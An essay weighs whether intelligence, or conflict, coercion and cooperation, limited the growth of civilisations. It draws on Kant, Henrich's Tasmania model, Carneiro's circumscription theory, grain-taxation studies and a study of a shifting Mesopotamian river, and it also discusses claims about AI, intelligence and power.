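# Is intelligence what limits the growth of civilisations? The role of conflict, coercion and misaligned interests

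## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Historians and social scientists have long asked what determines the size of a civilisation. For most of the past, people lived in bands and villages; today two states each govern more than a billion people. One answer is that intelligence sets the limit, so a society grows as far as the minds and ideas available to it allow. A rival answer is that war and coercion pushed people into larger groups, and that people's conflicting interests kept those groups from growing further or broke them apart. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has made the dispute matter in practice, because the two answers lead to different forecasts of what a large supply of cheap intelligence would do.

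### The two views

Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, holds the first view. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress". He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, and thinks that people could then in theory have anything else, given "good governance". On the rival view, good governance is the scarce thing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a deeper case in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that for millions of years predators grew claws and prey grew armour, and no species won. Then a species with soft fingers and no venom made steel, rifles and rockets. To the objection that success also takes money or weapons, he answers that human minds invented both. His argument rests mostly on comparing humans with other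 animals, including chimpanzees. The same reasoning extends to courts, treaties and tax offices, which are inventions too. In its strongest form, then, the first view is that where quarrels hold a society back, better minds will sooner or later devise the institution that settles them.

The rival view starts from the familiar observation that people often leave a problem unsolved even when they understand it well, because each of them would lose more than they gained by solving it. More intelligence would not obviously help, since tax evaders would have it as well as tax collectors, and so would the generals on both sides of a war. The view combines the work of historians and social scientists who trace the growth of states to warfare with that of researchers who study cooperation. Its strongest form is that intelligence is useful but would never have produced a large, coordinated civilisation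 on its own.

### Minds, knowledge and interests

Expansion means growth in the population, territory or resources that a society organises. For example, a town expands when it takes over a neighbouring suburb and starts taxing its residents and collecting their rubbish. Greater wisdom among a town's residents does not by itself count as expansion.

"Intelligence" has two meanings in this debate. Individual intelligence is the ability of a single mind to learn, reason and plan. A traveller whose train does not come uses it to work out another way home. Collective knowledge is the stock of skills, techniques and records that a group accumulates and that no member could invent alone. Baking bread depends on it, because no baker could work out from scratch how to breed wheat, mill it, keep yeast alive and build an oven. Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction in *Idea for a Universal History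 from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He argued that human reason can develop fully only in the species, because one person would have to live excessively long to learn its full use, so each generation has to pass its insights to the next.

The rival view rests on two problems about interests. The first, a collective action problem, is a situation in which everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each person gains more by leaving the contribution to others. For example, ten neighbours share a private road full of potholes. A day's work on the road takes effort worth £30 to the neighbour who does it and brings a benefit of £10 to each of the ten. If all ten work, each receives £100 of benefit for £30 of effort. But a neighbour who stays at home saves £30 and loses only £10, whatever the other nine do, so the potholes remain. Every neighbour may be able to work this out, and working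 it out faster would not get the road repaired.

What might fill it is a residents' association that can fine people who stay away. Someone then has to run the association, and that opens up the principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests and not their own. Car owners meet it whenever the mechanic who tells them what needs repair also profits from the repair. Kant described a political version of both problems. Each person wants a law that binds everyone and is tempted to exempt himself from it, so people need a master to enforce the law, but the master is human and needs a master in turn. He thought a complete solution impossible. (A further difficulty, the commitment problem, arises when a good deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.)

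### Binding constraints

Many things limit a society at once, so listing them doesn't show which one matters most. Economists who advise poor countries face the same problem. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argue that governments should look for the binding constraint, the factor whose relaxation would raise the outcome most if the others stayed the same. They object to giving governments a long list of reforms on the assumption that any reform is good and more are better.

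A shortage is not always a constraint in this sense. Hausmann and colleagues compared Brazil and El Salvador, where workers had few years of schooling by Latin American standards. If a lack of schooling held growth back, employers should have been paying a high premium for educated workers. Returns to education were just about the highest in the region in Brazil but below the regional average in El Salvador, which suggests that more graduates there would mainly have lowered graduates' pay. The same test for a society with few educated or inventive people is whether anyone was bidding for more of them or whether those it had were idle. The test can mislead when inventors capture little of what their work is worth to everyone else, a gap between private and social returns that Hausmann and colleagues also include in their framework.

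A constraint can make improvement elsewhere worthless. Imagine a state whose officials can plan for 10 million people, with grain stores, roads and a census to match, but whose loyalties and garrisons can hold only 1 million together. The state has 1 million people. It stays that size even if its officials learn to plan for 20 million, but it doubles if it learns to hold 2 million together. Further gains in cohesion enlarge it until it reaches 10 million, when planning becomes the binding constraint. The binding constraint can change in real economies too. In Hausmann and colleagues' reading of the Dominican Republic's history, modest reforms set off more than a decade of fast growth, after which weak institutions, tolerable until then, became the constraint and a banking crisis followed.

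Limits are seldom so absolute, and a second case lets each factor make up in part for the other. Let the scale of a society equal its intelligence to the power 0.2 times its cohesion to the power 0.8:

S = I^0.2 × C^0.8

Doubling intelligence multiplies scale by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, while doubling cohesion multiplies it by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Cohesion is therefore the binding constraint, though intelligence still has some effect. Intelligence would have to rise sixteenfold to match one doubling of cohesion. The first view keeps some force if intelligence becomes much easier to obtain, because a thousandfold increase would make the society about four times as large, whereas in the previous case it would have added nobody.

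The exponents are invented. Nobody has measured them, and there is not even an agreed unit in which a society's intelligence could double. With 0.8 and 0.2 the other way round, the same formula would favour the first view. The calculation also assumes that intelligence leaves cohesion alone, and much of the dispute is about that assumption. Smarter people might write better constitutions, or they might find better ways round them. The result moves a long way with the answer:

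| What a doubling of intelligence does to cohesion | Change in scale |
|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | +15% |
| Raises it by 41% | +52% |
| Doubles it | +100% |
| Lowers it by 16% | none |

Hausmann and colleagues allow for such effects. In their model, the gain from removing one distortion in an economy is the sum of a direct effect and its interactions with all the other distortions, which can shrink the gain or even turn it into a loss. Because advisers can rarely work out the interactions beforehand, they recommend going by the direct effects. A historian of civilisations cannot do the same, because both sides could agree that the direct effect of intelligence is small and still disagree about the main question. One side thinks that intelligence makes it easier to keep people united, and the other doubts it.

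In *Constraints to growth*, the economist Valerie Mercer-Blackman complains that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because almost anything can pass for a major constraint in some context. History has the same problem, since a determined historian could find a shortage of ideas or trust behind any empire that stopped growing. The claim that such a shortage limited growth becomes testable only when someone says what would have happened with more ideas or trust, and finds a comparable society that had more.

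### What drives growth and what limits it

A driver pushes expansion forward, while a constraint holds it back. People who stress conflict often claim both that conflict drove expansion and that conflicting interests limited it. They often don't separate these claims, though either can be true without the other.

Suppose two neighbouring polities (politically independent societies, of whatever size) grow because each fears the other. They conscript, tax and annex villages until both run out of land with enough rain to farm. Conflict drove their expansion and rainfall limited it. Now suppose a league of merchant towns has no enemies and grows through trade, but stops growing when its members cannot agree on who should pay to dredge their shared harbour. Trade drove the league's growth and conflicting interests limited it. More intelligence might help the two polities a good deal, because their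 engineers could learn to irrigate. The towns already know how to dredge a harbour, so more intelligence would help them only if it made them readier to agree.

Kant's essay is an early statement that conflict drives development. Nature, he wrote, develops human capacities through "unsocial sociability". People are drawn into society but resist one another within it, because each wants everything his own way. Expecting opposition, each person overcomes his laziness and strives for rank among companions he can neither tolerate nor leave. Kant thought that human talents would have stayed hidden in a life of perfect harmony. He compared people to trees, which grow tall and straight in a forest because they compete for light, but grow crooked when they stand alone. If he was right, intelligence is partly a product of conflict, and anyone who credits a society's growth to its clever people must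 also explain what made them exert themselves.

In the same essay, Kant also describes conflict as holding back human development. Wars, and the constant readiness for war, use up the powers of states and "stunt the full development of human nature". Exhaustion should eventually drive states into a league under common law. Kant saw a danger in this outcome, because human vitality might become dormant under a secure peace. Removing conflict as a constraint on development might therefore also remove it as a driver.

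Kant's essay is weak evidence. It is about the growth of talents and law rather than of territory or population, and it assumes that nature has a purpose for humanity. *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009), a chapter in a scholarly volume on the essay, explains that an "idea" in Kant's technical sense is a concept of reason whose proper use is to guide inquiry. On this reading, unsocial sociability is a suggestion about what to investigate.

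### Is intelligence power?

Some recent writers on AI challenge the first view on different grounds, doubting that power over other people comes from intelligence. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), an interviewer who covers AI, begins with a definition he had once offered himself, that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. He concedes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids this absurdity, but the people who are most intelligent by that definition, such as physicists, are not the most powerful. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of citizens regard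 the government as legitimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. They divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over advanced AI.

The usual reply is that intelligence helps people win authority and trust. One of Patel's readers put this simply by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that nerds do not run the world. But the book uses "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes charisma as much as engineering. *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the middle position that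 the most politically powerful people are not the smartest but may be smarter than they seem, because people don't usually think of the mental side of charisma as intelligence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen and researched the topics, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. But the AI had been sending about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words in a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to human length and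 speed, its lead over debaters who had since trained against it fell to zero. Its advantage seems to have come from giving more information rather than from understanding the listener better. Changing someone's opinion in a quarter of an hour is also much less than gaining the standing authority to tax or command.

The reply shows that intelligence is an input to power, but its definition of intelligence is too broad. If everything in the brain that brings success counts as intelligence, the first view is true by definition. If intelligence is instead the ability to learn, reason and plan, whether it wins trust remains an open question. Patel gives a reason to think it might do so for whole societies. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he notes that IQ predicts a person's income only modestly but correlates strongly with national prosperity, which he attributes to smarter societies saving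 and cooperating more. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, with many people like him, built an empire. The national correlation doesn't settle whether intelligence has this effect, because wealth and schooling also raise test scores.

"More intelligence" can also mean smarter individuals or a larger stock of knowledge, and either one side of a conflict or every side can gain it. For any case of growth, from the first states to groups of AI agents, we can ask what drove the expansion, what limited it, and what more intelligence would have changed.

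## The long delay between modern brains and the first states

People had modern brains for a very long time before any of them lived in a state. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called this the sapient paradox. He distinguished a "speciation" phase, in which modern humans emerged in Africa, from a "tectonic" phase covering the last 10,000 years, in which people domesticated plants and animals, settled down and built cities. *The sapient paradox* (Bownds, 2009) quotes the psychologist Merlin Donald, who put the gap between the phases at well over 50,000 years. Anyone who thinks intelligence limits a society's growth has to explain this delay.

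The length of the delay depends on what counts as a modern brain. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Their braincases were about as large as ours, but longer and lower. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found that the rounder modern shape emerged gradually, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Behaviour also changed gradually. *Mother Schema, Obstetric Dilemma, and the Origin of Behavioral Modernity* dates the change to between roughly 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, based on beads, pigments, grave goods and long-distance trade. Even if we count from 35,000 years ago, nearly 30,000 years passed before the first city-states.

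Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, estimated how large the largest human groups were at each stage:

| Date | Society | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15,000 years ago | Foraging band | 25–40 |
| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Large Natufian village in the Levant | 100–200 |
| 8,700–8,500 years ago | Çatalhöyük in Anatolia | at least 3,500 |
| After 5,800 years ago | Uruk in Mesopotamia, with its hinterland | about 90,000 |
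| 5,100 years ago | Egypt under its first single king | about 900,000 |
| 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire | 17–35 million |
| 1982 | China | 1 billion |

Carmel counts an increase of seven orders of magnitude in the population of the largest polity, from hundreds of people to billions. He records only new highs and leaves out the collapses between them, so growth was less steady than it looks in his table.

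### What a constant can and cannot explain

The usual argument from these dates is that if individual intelligence stayed roughly the same while polities grew ten-million-fold, a rise in intelligence cannot be the reason they grew. Intelligence could still have been necessary. If a field yields ten times as much wheat as last year from the same soil, the soil doesn't explain the increase, although nothing would have grown without it.

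This inference has a gap, because a constant ability can produce growth, as a constant interest rate does. To grow ten-million-fold in 300,000 years, a society has to double about 23 times, or once every 13,000 years. People whose minds never changed might manage that by adding a little to what their parents knew. But at that steady pace, about 22 of the 23 doublings would have come before the first Natufian villages, whereas nearly all of them actually came afterwards.

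Accelerating growth fits the dates better. If larger populations invent more, each gain speeds up the next, so growth can stay nearly flat for a very long time and then rise steeply without any change in intelligence. The delay is therefore evidence against the idea that people had to become cleverer before they could build states. But we can't tell from the delay whether they lacked accumulated knowledge, which intelligent people produce, or something that had little to do with intelligence.

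### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's argument for the power of intelligence starts much further back, when the human and chimpanzee lineages separated some six or seven million years ago. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. That is a modest difference across the whole range of possible minds, but the difference in power is so great that chimpanzees survive in the wild only where people leave them enough forest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same comparison at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014). He credits a modest advantage in general intelligence with giving us language, technology and complex social organisation, and says this advantage compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the last.

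On this view the delay was short, because 300,000 years is only about a twentieth of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before that. No other species built a state, and nobody expects chimpanzees to build one in another 300,000 years. By this argument, the change in brains was decisive, and farming, writing and armies followed from it after a lag. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both infer that if a small step up from the chimpanzee brought so much, a further step with AI might bring as much again.

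The anthropologist Joseph Henrich replies that the comparison attributes to brains what is due to culture. The human has inherited language, fire, cooking and techniques tested over thousands of years, while the chimpanzee has inherited almost nothing of the kind. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that without this inheritance an individual human is not much more capable than another ape. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that builds on his book, gives the example of European explorers who starved in the Arctic. Their brains were no worse than those of the Inuit, but they did not know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothing. The essay also points out that many generations of Romans failed to think of the numerals that children now learn in their first years at school. It then claims that humans and chimpanzees hardly differ in individual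 intelligence, but neither example shows this, because both compare humans with other humans.

Chimpanzees raised in human homes are a problem for that claim, because they had plenty of human culture to copy and none of them learned what an ordinary child learns. Culture seems to need a brain that has crossed some threshold. Henrich does not deny this. He describes a start-up problem in which a bigger brain is a net advantage only when there is a lot to learn, but there is a lot to learn only when brains are already good at learning. He suggests that our ancestors escaped the problem after they came down from the trees, when they had free hands, found one another's tools and lived in larger groups for protection against predators. From then on, better learners built up more culture, which in turn favoured better learners. He admits that much of this is speculation. Richerson and Boyd, in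 *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, give a similar two-stage account, in which humans evolved the capacity for cumulative culture over several hundred thousand years and built complex societies only later.

Both sides can therefore accept a threshold, but they disagree about what happens above it. Yudkowsky thinks more intelligence keeps bringing large returns. Henrich argues that the great jump came from being able to accumulate culture at all, and that a society's progress then depended heavily on how many people were learning from one another. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't settle this, because chimpanzees are below the threshold. A better test is to compare groups of people who had similar brains but different population sizes.

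### Group size and lost skills

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, made such a comparison for the period before farming. In their simulation, learners first copied a parent and could then improve by copying someone more skilled. Groups that lived close together, or exchanged many migrants, maintained a higher level of skill than scattered ones. The team then used genetic data to estimate past populations. According to a summary by the anthropology blogger Dienekes (2009), they found similar densities in Europe, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa at the times when modern behaviour first appeared in each. Population density could therefore explain why complex tools and symbols became established in western Eurasia about 45,000 years ago, when many of the same features had appeared in southern Africa 45,000 years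 earlier and then disappeared. On this account, the people of southern Africa had the necessary brains but lost the new skills when their population thinned out.

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses Tasmania to study how such a loss might happen. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had apparently lost some of their tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, people left one bone tool for every three stone ones 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

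In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. But learners also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on β, so a few of them surpass their teacher through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. With N learners, the average skill z changes in each generation by

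Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from picking the best of many attempts. Skill accumulates only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that number, skill decays until people are left with something easier to learn.

Henrich estimated that Tasmania's 4,000 inhabitants included about 800 effective learners. The following figures compare that number with a pool of 4,000 learners. They set β at 1, and the values of α are invented for illustration:

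| Loss in copying (α) | Change in skill with 4,000 learners | Change in skill with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (an easy skill) | +3.87 | +2.26 |
| 7 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 (a hard skill) | +0.87 | −0.74 |

The small population keeps improving at the easy skill while it loses the hard one. Henrich saw this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared.

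In the middle row, learners who lose 7 units in copying instead of 8 can keep improving with only 800 people, rather than about 1,700. Because the model uses the logarithm of N, a small improvement in learning can have the same effect as a large increase in population. Henrich assumes that all humans have the same cognitive abilities, so he has no reason to dwell on this, but a defender of the first view could point out that, in this model, cleverer people would have kept more of their knowledge. So would people with better teaching, which also lowers α.

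Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians did not need the missing tools in their climate. Henrich's counterexample is the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who also hunted seals on a cold and windy coast. They had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes, and their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

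Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both models. They object that the effect of population disappears if children learn only from their parents, who are the main teachers in many small societies. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the Tasmanian model already allowed for this. If people copy the most skilled person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change more slowly, but the number of learners needed to keep them is the same. The effect disappears only if nobody ever copies anyone but a parent. The reply is the stronger argument, since people in small societies do learn from noted hunters and shamans.

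The evidence from Tasmania is harder to defend. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing it on a rough stone. The same people later made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were surely harder to make. Henrich had called the canoes crude, but his critics call them seaworthy. The reply left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

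Wider comparisons give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause, and only two supported an effect of population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, also supported an effect, although Collard was one of Vaesen's co-authors. It found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. *Expanding the causal menu* notes that among foragers, the risk of running out of food has predicted toolkits better than population size has. Henrich and colleagues object that such studies use census counts, when what matters is how many people share information, and a small band may share information with many neighbours.

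Experimental results are also mixed. The reply cites several experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who could study one earlier paper plane made planes that flew further over successive rounds. Those who could study two or four did not improve, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

The evidence that population size and contact explain the sapient paradox is weaker still. Newer genetic estimates cited by Vaesen and colleagues suggest that Africa's population was shrinking when modern behaviour appeared there, and that Europe's was at a low point when it appeared in Europe. Larger populations and more contact probably help people keep what they know, but nobody has shown that small populations or too little contact caused the long delay.

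### An Ice Age too unstable for farming

Farming may have been impossible for most of the period. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, cited evidence from ice and ocean cores that the last Ice Age was dry, that the air held little carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow, and that the climate changed sharply over short periods. Foragers can move or switch to another food when the weather turns, but farmers depend for the year on a few species, which take many generations of sowing and harvesting to domesticate. After the climate settled about 11,700 years ago, several separate populations began to use plants more intensively. It is unlikely that they all became clever enough to do so at the same time.

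More recent work supports a role for climate without agreeing on the mechanism. Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* describes a study which found that, in every known centre of domestication, people began to domesticate plants after conditions had improved and local populations had become denser. The researchers could not tell whether settled, comfortable communities or groups on the margins took the first steps. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* attributes the start of farming to seasonality, which gave people a reason to settle and store food for the lean months. The paper also notes that the first farmers consumed less per head than foragers, so farming was not an obvious improvement that earlier people lacked the intelligence to notice.

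A mild climate was probably necessary for farming, but it was not enough. The world was also warm between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when people with brains as large as ours already lived in Africa, yet no trace of farming survives from that time. Perhaps they had too little collective knowledge, or perhaps their brains, which were not yet fully modern in shape, worked differently. During the Ice Age, though, climate seems to have been the limiting factor. Greater intelligence might have helped foragers hunt and store food, but it could not have made the climate more stable.

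### Did people's brains keep changing?

This argument assumes that minds stayed roughly the same, but genetic evolution did not stop when our species appeared. Herding populations, for example, evolved so that many adults could digest milk. Some anthropologists think that farming sped up genetic change. If the brain also improved late, the first states may have had to wait for greater intelligence after all.

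The Americas are strong evidence against the idea that states had to wait for a late genetic change. The ancestors of Native Americans separated from the peoples of Eurasia long before anyone farmed, and Native Americans developed both farming and states independently. Any genetic change that states required must have happened either before the separation, which still leaves a delay of roughly 10,000 years or more, or separately in both populations.

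Brain size doesn't support the claim either. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on what others knew. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that most of the skulls in that analysis came from the last hundred years, leaving few older ones to date a change, and they found no shrinkage in their own analysis. The dispute continues, but neither side thinks brains got larger as states grew. Size is a crude measure of ability, though. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, and a useful change in wiring would leave no mark on a skull.

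### Conflict was there all along

The comparison with chimpanzees makes it very likely that individual intelligence was necessary for states. But it was not sufficient, since people capable of living in states went without them for tens of thousands of years. The dates don't support the conclusion that conflict supplied what was missing.

Conflict is much older than states. Chimpanzees raid and kill their neighbours. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, many of the skeletons in a cemetery more than 13,000 years old, from before anyone in the region farmed, have wounds from spears or arrows. If a constant cannot explain a change, the mere presence of violence cannot explain the first states any better than that of intelligence can. Anyone who credits war with creating states has to explain how the effects of war changed, and why a city-state did not appear in Mesopotamia until about 6,000 years after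 the climate settled.

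## The first states: coercion or cooperation

The earliest known city-states grew up in southern Mesopotamia, the plain around the lower Tigris and Euphrates in what is now Iraq. Too little rain falls there for crops. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) reports that much of the area was marsh until about 3500 BCE, and that people lived on fish, shellfish, waterfowl and livestock they grazed there. They belonged to lineages, large family groups with a common ancestor, whose leaders settled quarrels and organised shared work. Most early cities were clusters of neighbourhoods that each ran their own affairs. A few, including Uruk, then acquired a government with authority over the lineages, and by 2700 BCE such governments ruled about a quarter of the plain.

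Scholars disagree about why people who had lived without rulers came to obey them. Some think a stronger group forced everyone else to pay tribute. Others think people set up governments to do things they could not manage separately, such as keeping the peace or digging a long canal.

### Carneiro's circumscription theory

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that states arose through force. He accepted that war was far more common than states, so war alone could not have produced them. He thought it also mattered whether the losers could leave. Villages in the Amazon basin fought often, but forest was plentiful, so a beaten village could move away and clear new fields. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in short, narrow valleys between the mountains and the sea, with desert on either side. Carneiro called such land circumscribed.

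In his account, a few small villages settle in a valley of this kind. As their numbers grow, some families leave to found new villages, until no good land remains. Farmers then build terraces and irrigate to get more from the land they have. When that is no longer enough, villages that used to fight for revenge or prestige begin to fight for land. The losers have nowhere to go, so they pay tribute to the winners or come directly under their rule. Villages become chiefdoms, and the chiefdoms fight until one of them rules the valley. By then the victors have a state, with the people they need to collect taxes, raise armies and direct labour.

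The more a family could harvest elsewhere, the less a conqueror can take before it would do better to leave. Suppose a family harvests ten sacks of grain in the valley and could harvest three at the edge of the desert. A conqueror can then take up to seven sacks. If the family could harvest nine sacks in the next stretch of forest, he could take only up to one.

Recent studies support this part of the theory. Allen and colleagues cite several that found states in places that were harder to leave. In one of them, *Pharaoh's Cage* (2019), the economists Laura Mayoral and Ola Olsson studied ancient Egypt, where desert confined farmers to the Nile valley. The state grew weaker when more rain fell outside the valley, which made it easier to leave. But any ruler would find it easier to tax people who couldn't leave, including a ruler who had come to power peacefully, so these studies don't show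 that conquest founded the first states.

Southern Mesopotamia fits the theory fairly well. The number of known settlements rose from six around 5500 BCE to 54 around 4500 BCE and 511 around 3500 BCE. The marshes then dried out, and by about 3000 BCE people could farm only close to the rivers, with desert beyond. The drying might explain why the first states formed when they did, which fixed features such as mountains cannot. But Uruk had public buildings around 3900 BCE, several centuries before the marshes dried.

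### Why grain and not cassava

A conqueror also needs something to take. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, think the rise of states depended on the kind of food people grew. Farmers harvest cereals at a known season and have to store them for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Cassava, a tropical root, is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest. Roots are also about 70 per cent water, which makes them heavy to transport. The more usual explanation is that farming produced a surplus, which fed rulers, soldiers and scribes. Mayshar and his colleagues object that extra food normally leads to a larger population, which eats the surplus.

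On this theory, rulers can live off farmers who previously had no surplus, because the tax itself creates one. Suppose that N families harvest 10√N sacks of grain between them, and that each family needs one sack to survive. The population settles at 100 families, who harvest 100 sacks and eat them all. Then a ruler starts taking a fifth of every harvest. Some families die out or leave, and the rest harvest more each because they have more land. The population settles again at 64 families, who harvest 80 sacks, eat 64 and hand over 16.

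The political scientist James Scott made a similar case for general readers in *Against the Grain* (2017). Officials can see grain ripening above ground, and they can measure, divide and ship it. "History records no cassava states", he wrote, and none based on yams, taro, breadfruit or sweet potatoes.

Mayshar and colleagues tested the idea on 1,248 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a collection of descriptions of pre-industrial peoples. The atlas ranks each society's political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community up to a large state. Societies that grew cereals ranked 0.70 levels higher on average than the others, but this may have been because rulers made their subjects grow grain. To rule this out, they used climate data to estimate how many more calories a hectare would yield under the best cereal than under the best root crop. Rulers couldn't change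 this figure, and it predicted fairly well which societies grew cereals. Using only the differences in crops predicted by this figure, they estimated that growing cereals raised a society's hierarchy by slightly more than one level, enough to turn a large chiefdom into a state. Once they accounted for the effect of cereals, the productivity of the land had no significant effect on hierarchy.

The productivity of the land and the advantage of cereals are hard to separate, because the correlation between them is nearly 0.8. The result depends on the places where they differ. Most of the descriptions also date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, thousands of years after the first states. The team therefore looked at ancient cities and ruins, and at what happened after 1492, when crops began to cross the Atlantic in both directions. Hierarchy increased where the new crops improved the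 position of cereals relative to roots, but greater productivity in general had no such effect. (Other researchers have since tested the theory with Seshat, a databank of historical societies.)

The evidence that grain favours states is therefore quite good, but the evidence that it does so through taxation is weaker. Cereal growers did pay heavier taxes, but only 56 societies had usable tax records. Mayshar and colleagues also point out that villagers might want a leader to manage a common granary, or to keep order so they can trade. In either case grain would lead to states through cooperation. Their own model combines coercion and cooperation. Stored grain attracts bandits, and a selfish ruler who drives the bandits away can leave the farmers better off even after taxing them.

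Grain, like mountains, helps explain where states formed more than when they formed. People in the region had grown cereals for thousands of years before any of them lived in a state.

### When the river moved away

Allen and colleagues identified a river shift that dates to around 2850 BCE, when heavy rain in what are now Turkey and Syria swelled the river that watered the plain. The river broke through its natural banks and took a new course within weeks, typically 30 to 40 kilometres from the old one. Farmers downstream of the break, who had taken water straight from the river, now lived in a desert, while nothing changed for those upstream.

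If rulers founded states to exploit farmers, we would expect them to have chosen places that still had water and crops, because land without water produced nothing to tax. If people instead formed governments because they needed to cooperate, we would expect states to have appeared where the river had moved away, because farmers there needed long canals that no lineage could build alone.

The researchers divided the plain into squares of five kilometres by five and traced them through five archaeological periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. They compared the change in squares that lost their river with the change in squares whose access to water stayed the same. If both kinds had simply been getting more states over time, the comparison would show no effect. Before the river moved, the two groups had developed in much the same way. Afterwards they differed:

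| Outcome | Effect of losing the river | Average over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +14 percentage points | 6% |
| Canal nearby | +12 percentage points | 28% |
| Defensive wall in the nearest city | +11 percentage points | 14% |
| Written tablets in the nearest city, a sign of tribute | +21 percentage points | 19% |
| Palaces and temples in the nearest city | +0.44 | 0.70 |

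Nearly all of the effect on states came from new states, such as Nippur, Adab and Umma, rather than from older states, such as Uruk, taking over the dry land.

The plain slopes gently towards the south-east, so one canal could serve a row of settlements running from north to south, while settlements in a row from east to west each needed their own. Losing the river raised a settlement's chance of belonging to a state by 22 percentage points where settlements could share a canal, but had no effect where they could not. This is hard to explain by conquest alone, since drought and crowding should have caused fights over land in both cases.

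The new governments seem to have grown out of the lineages. The *lugal*, or "big man", who headed the leading lineage, appears in their records only after the river moved. He had no enforceable authority over ordinary people and worked through the heads of the other lineages, who themselves supplied the labour for the canals. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) reports similarly gradual growth in Island Southeast Asia and the Pacific, where societies added levels of hierarchy one at a time and sometimes lost them.

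### How far the river study settles the matter

The study has two important limits. Five cities, including Uruk, already had administrative buildings before the river moved, so the results concern how government spread to neighbouring towns and do not explain the very first government at Uruk. Also, although the main estimate used 932 squares, much of the result comes from one flood and about five new states. The effect remained after an adjustment for similarities between neighbouring squares, but a result that relies so heavily on one event could still be misleading.

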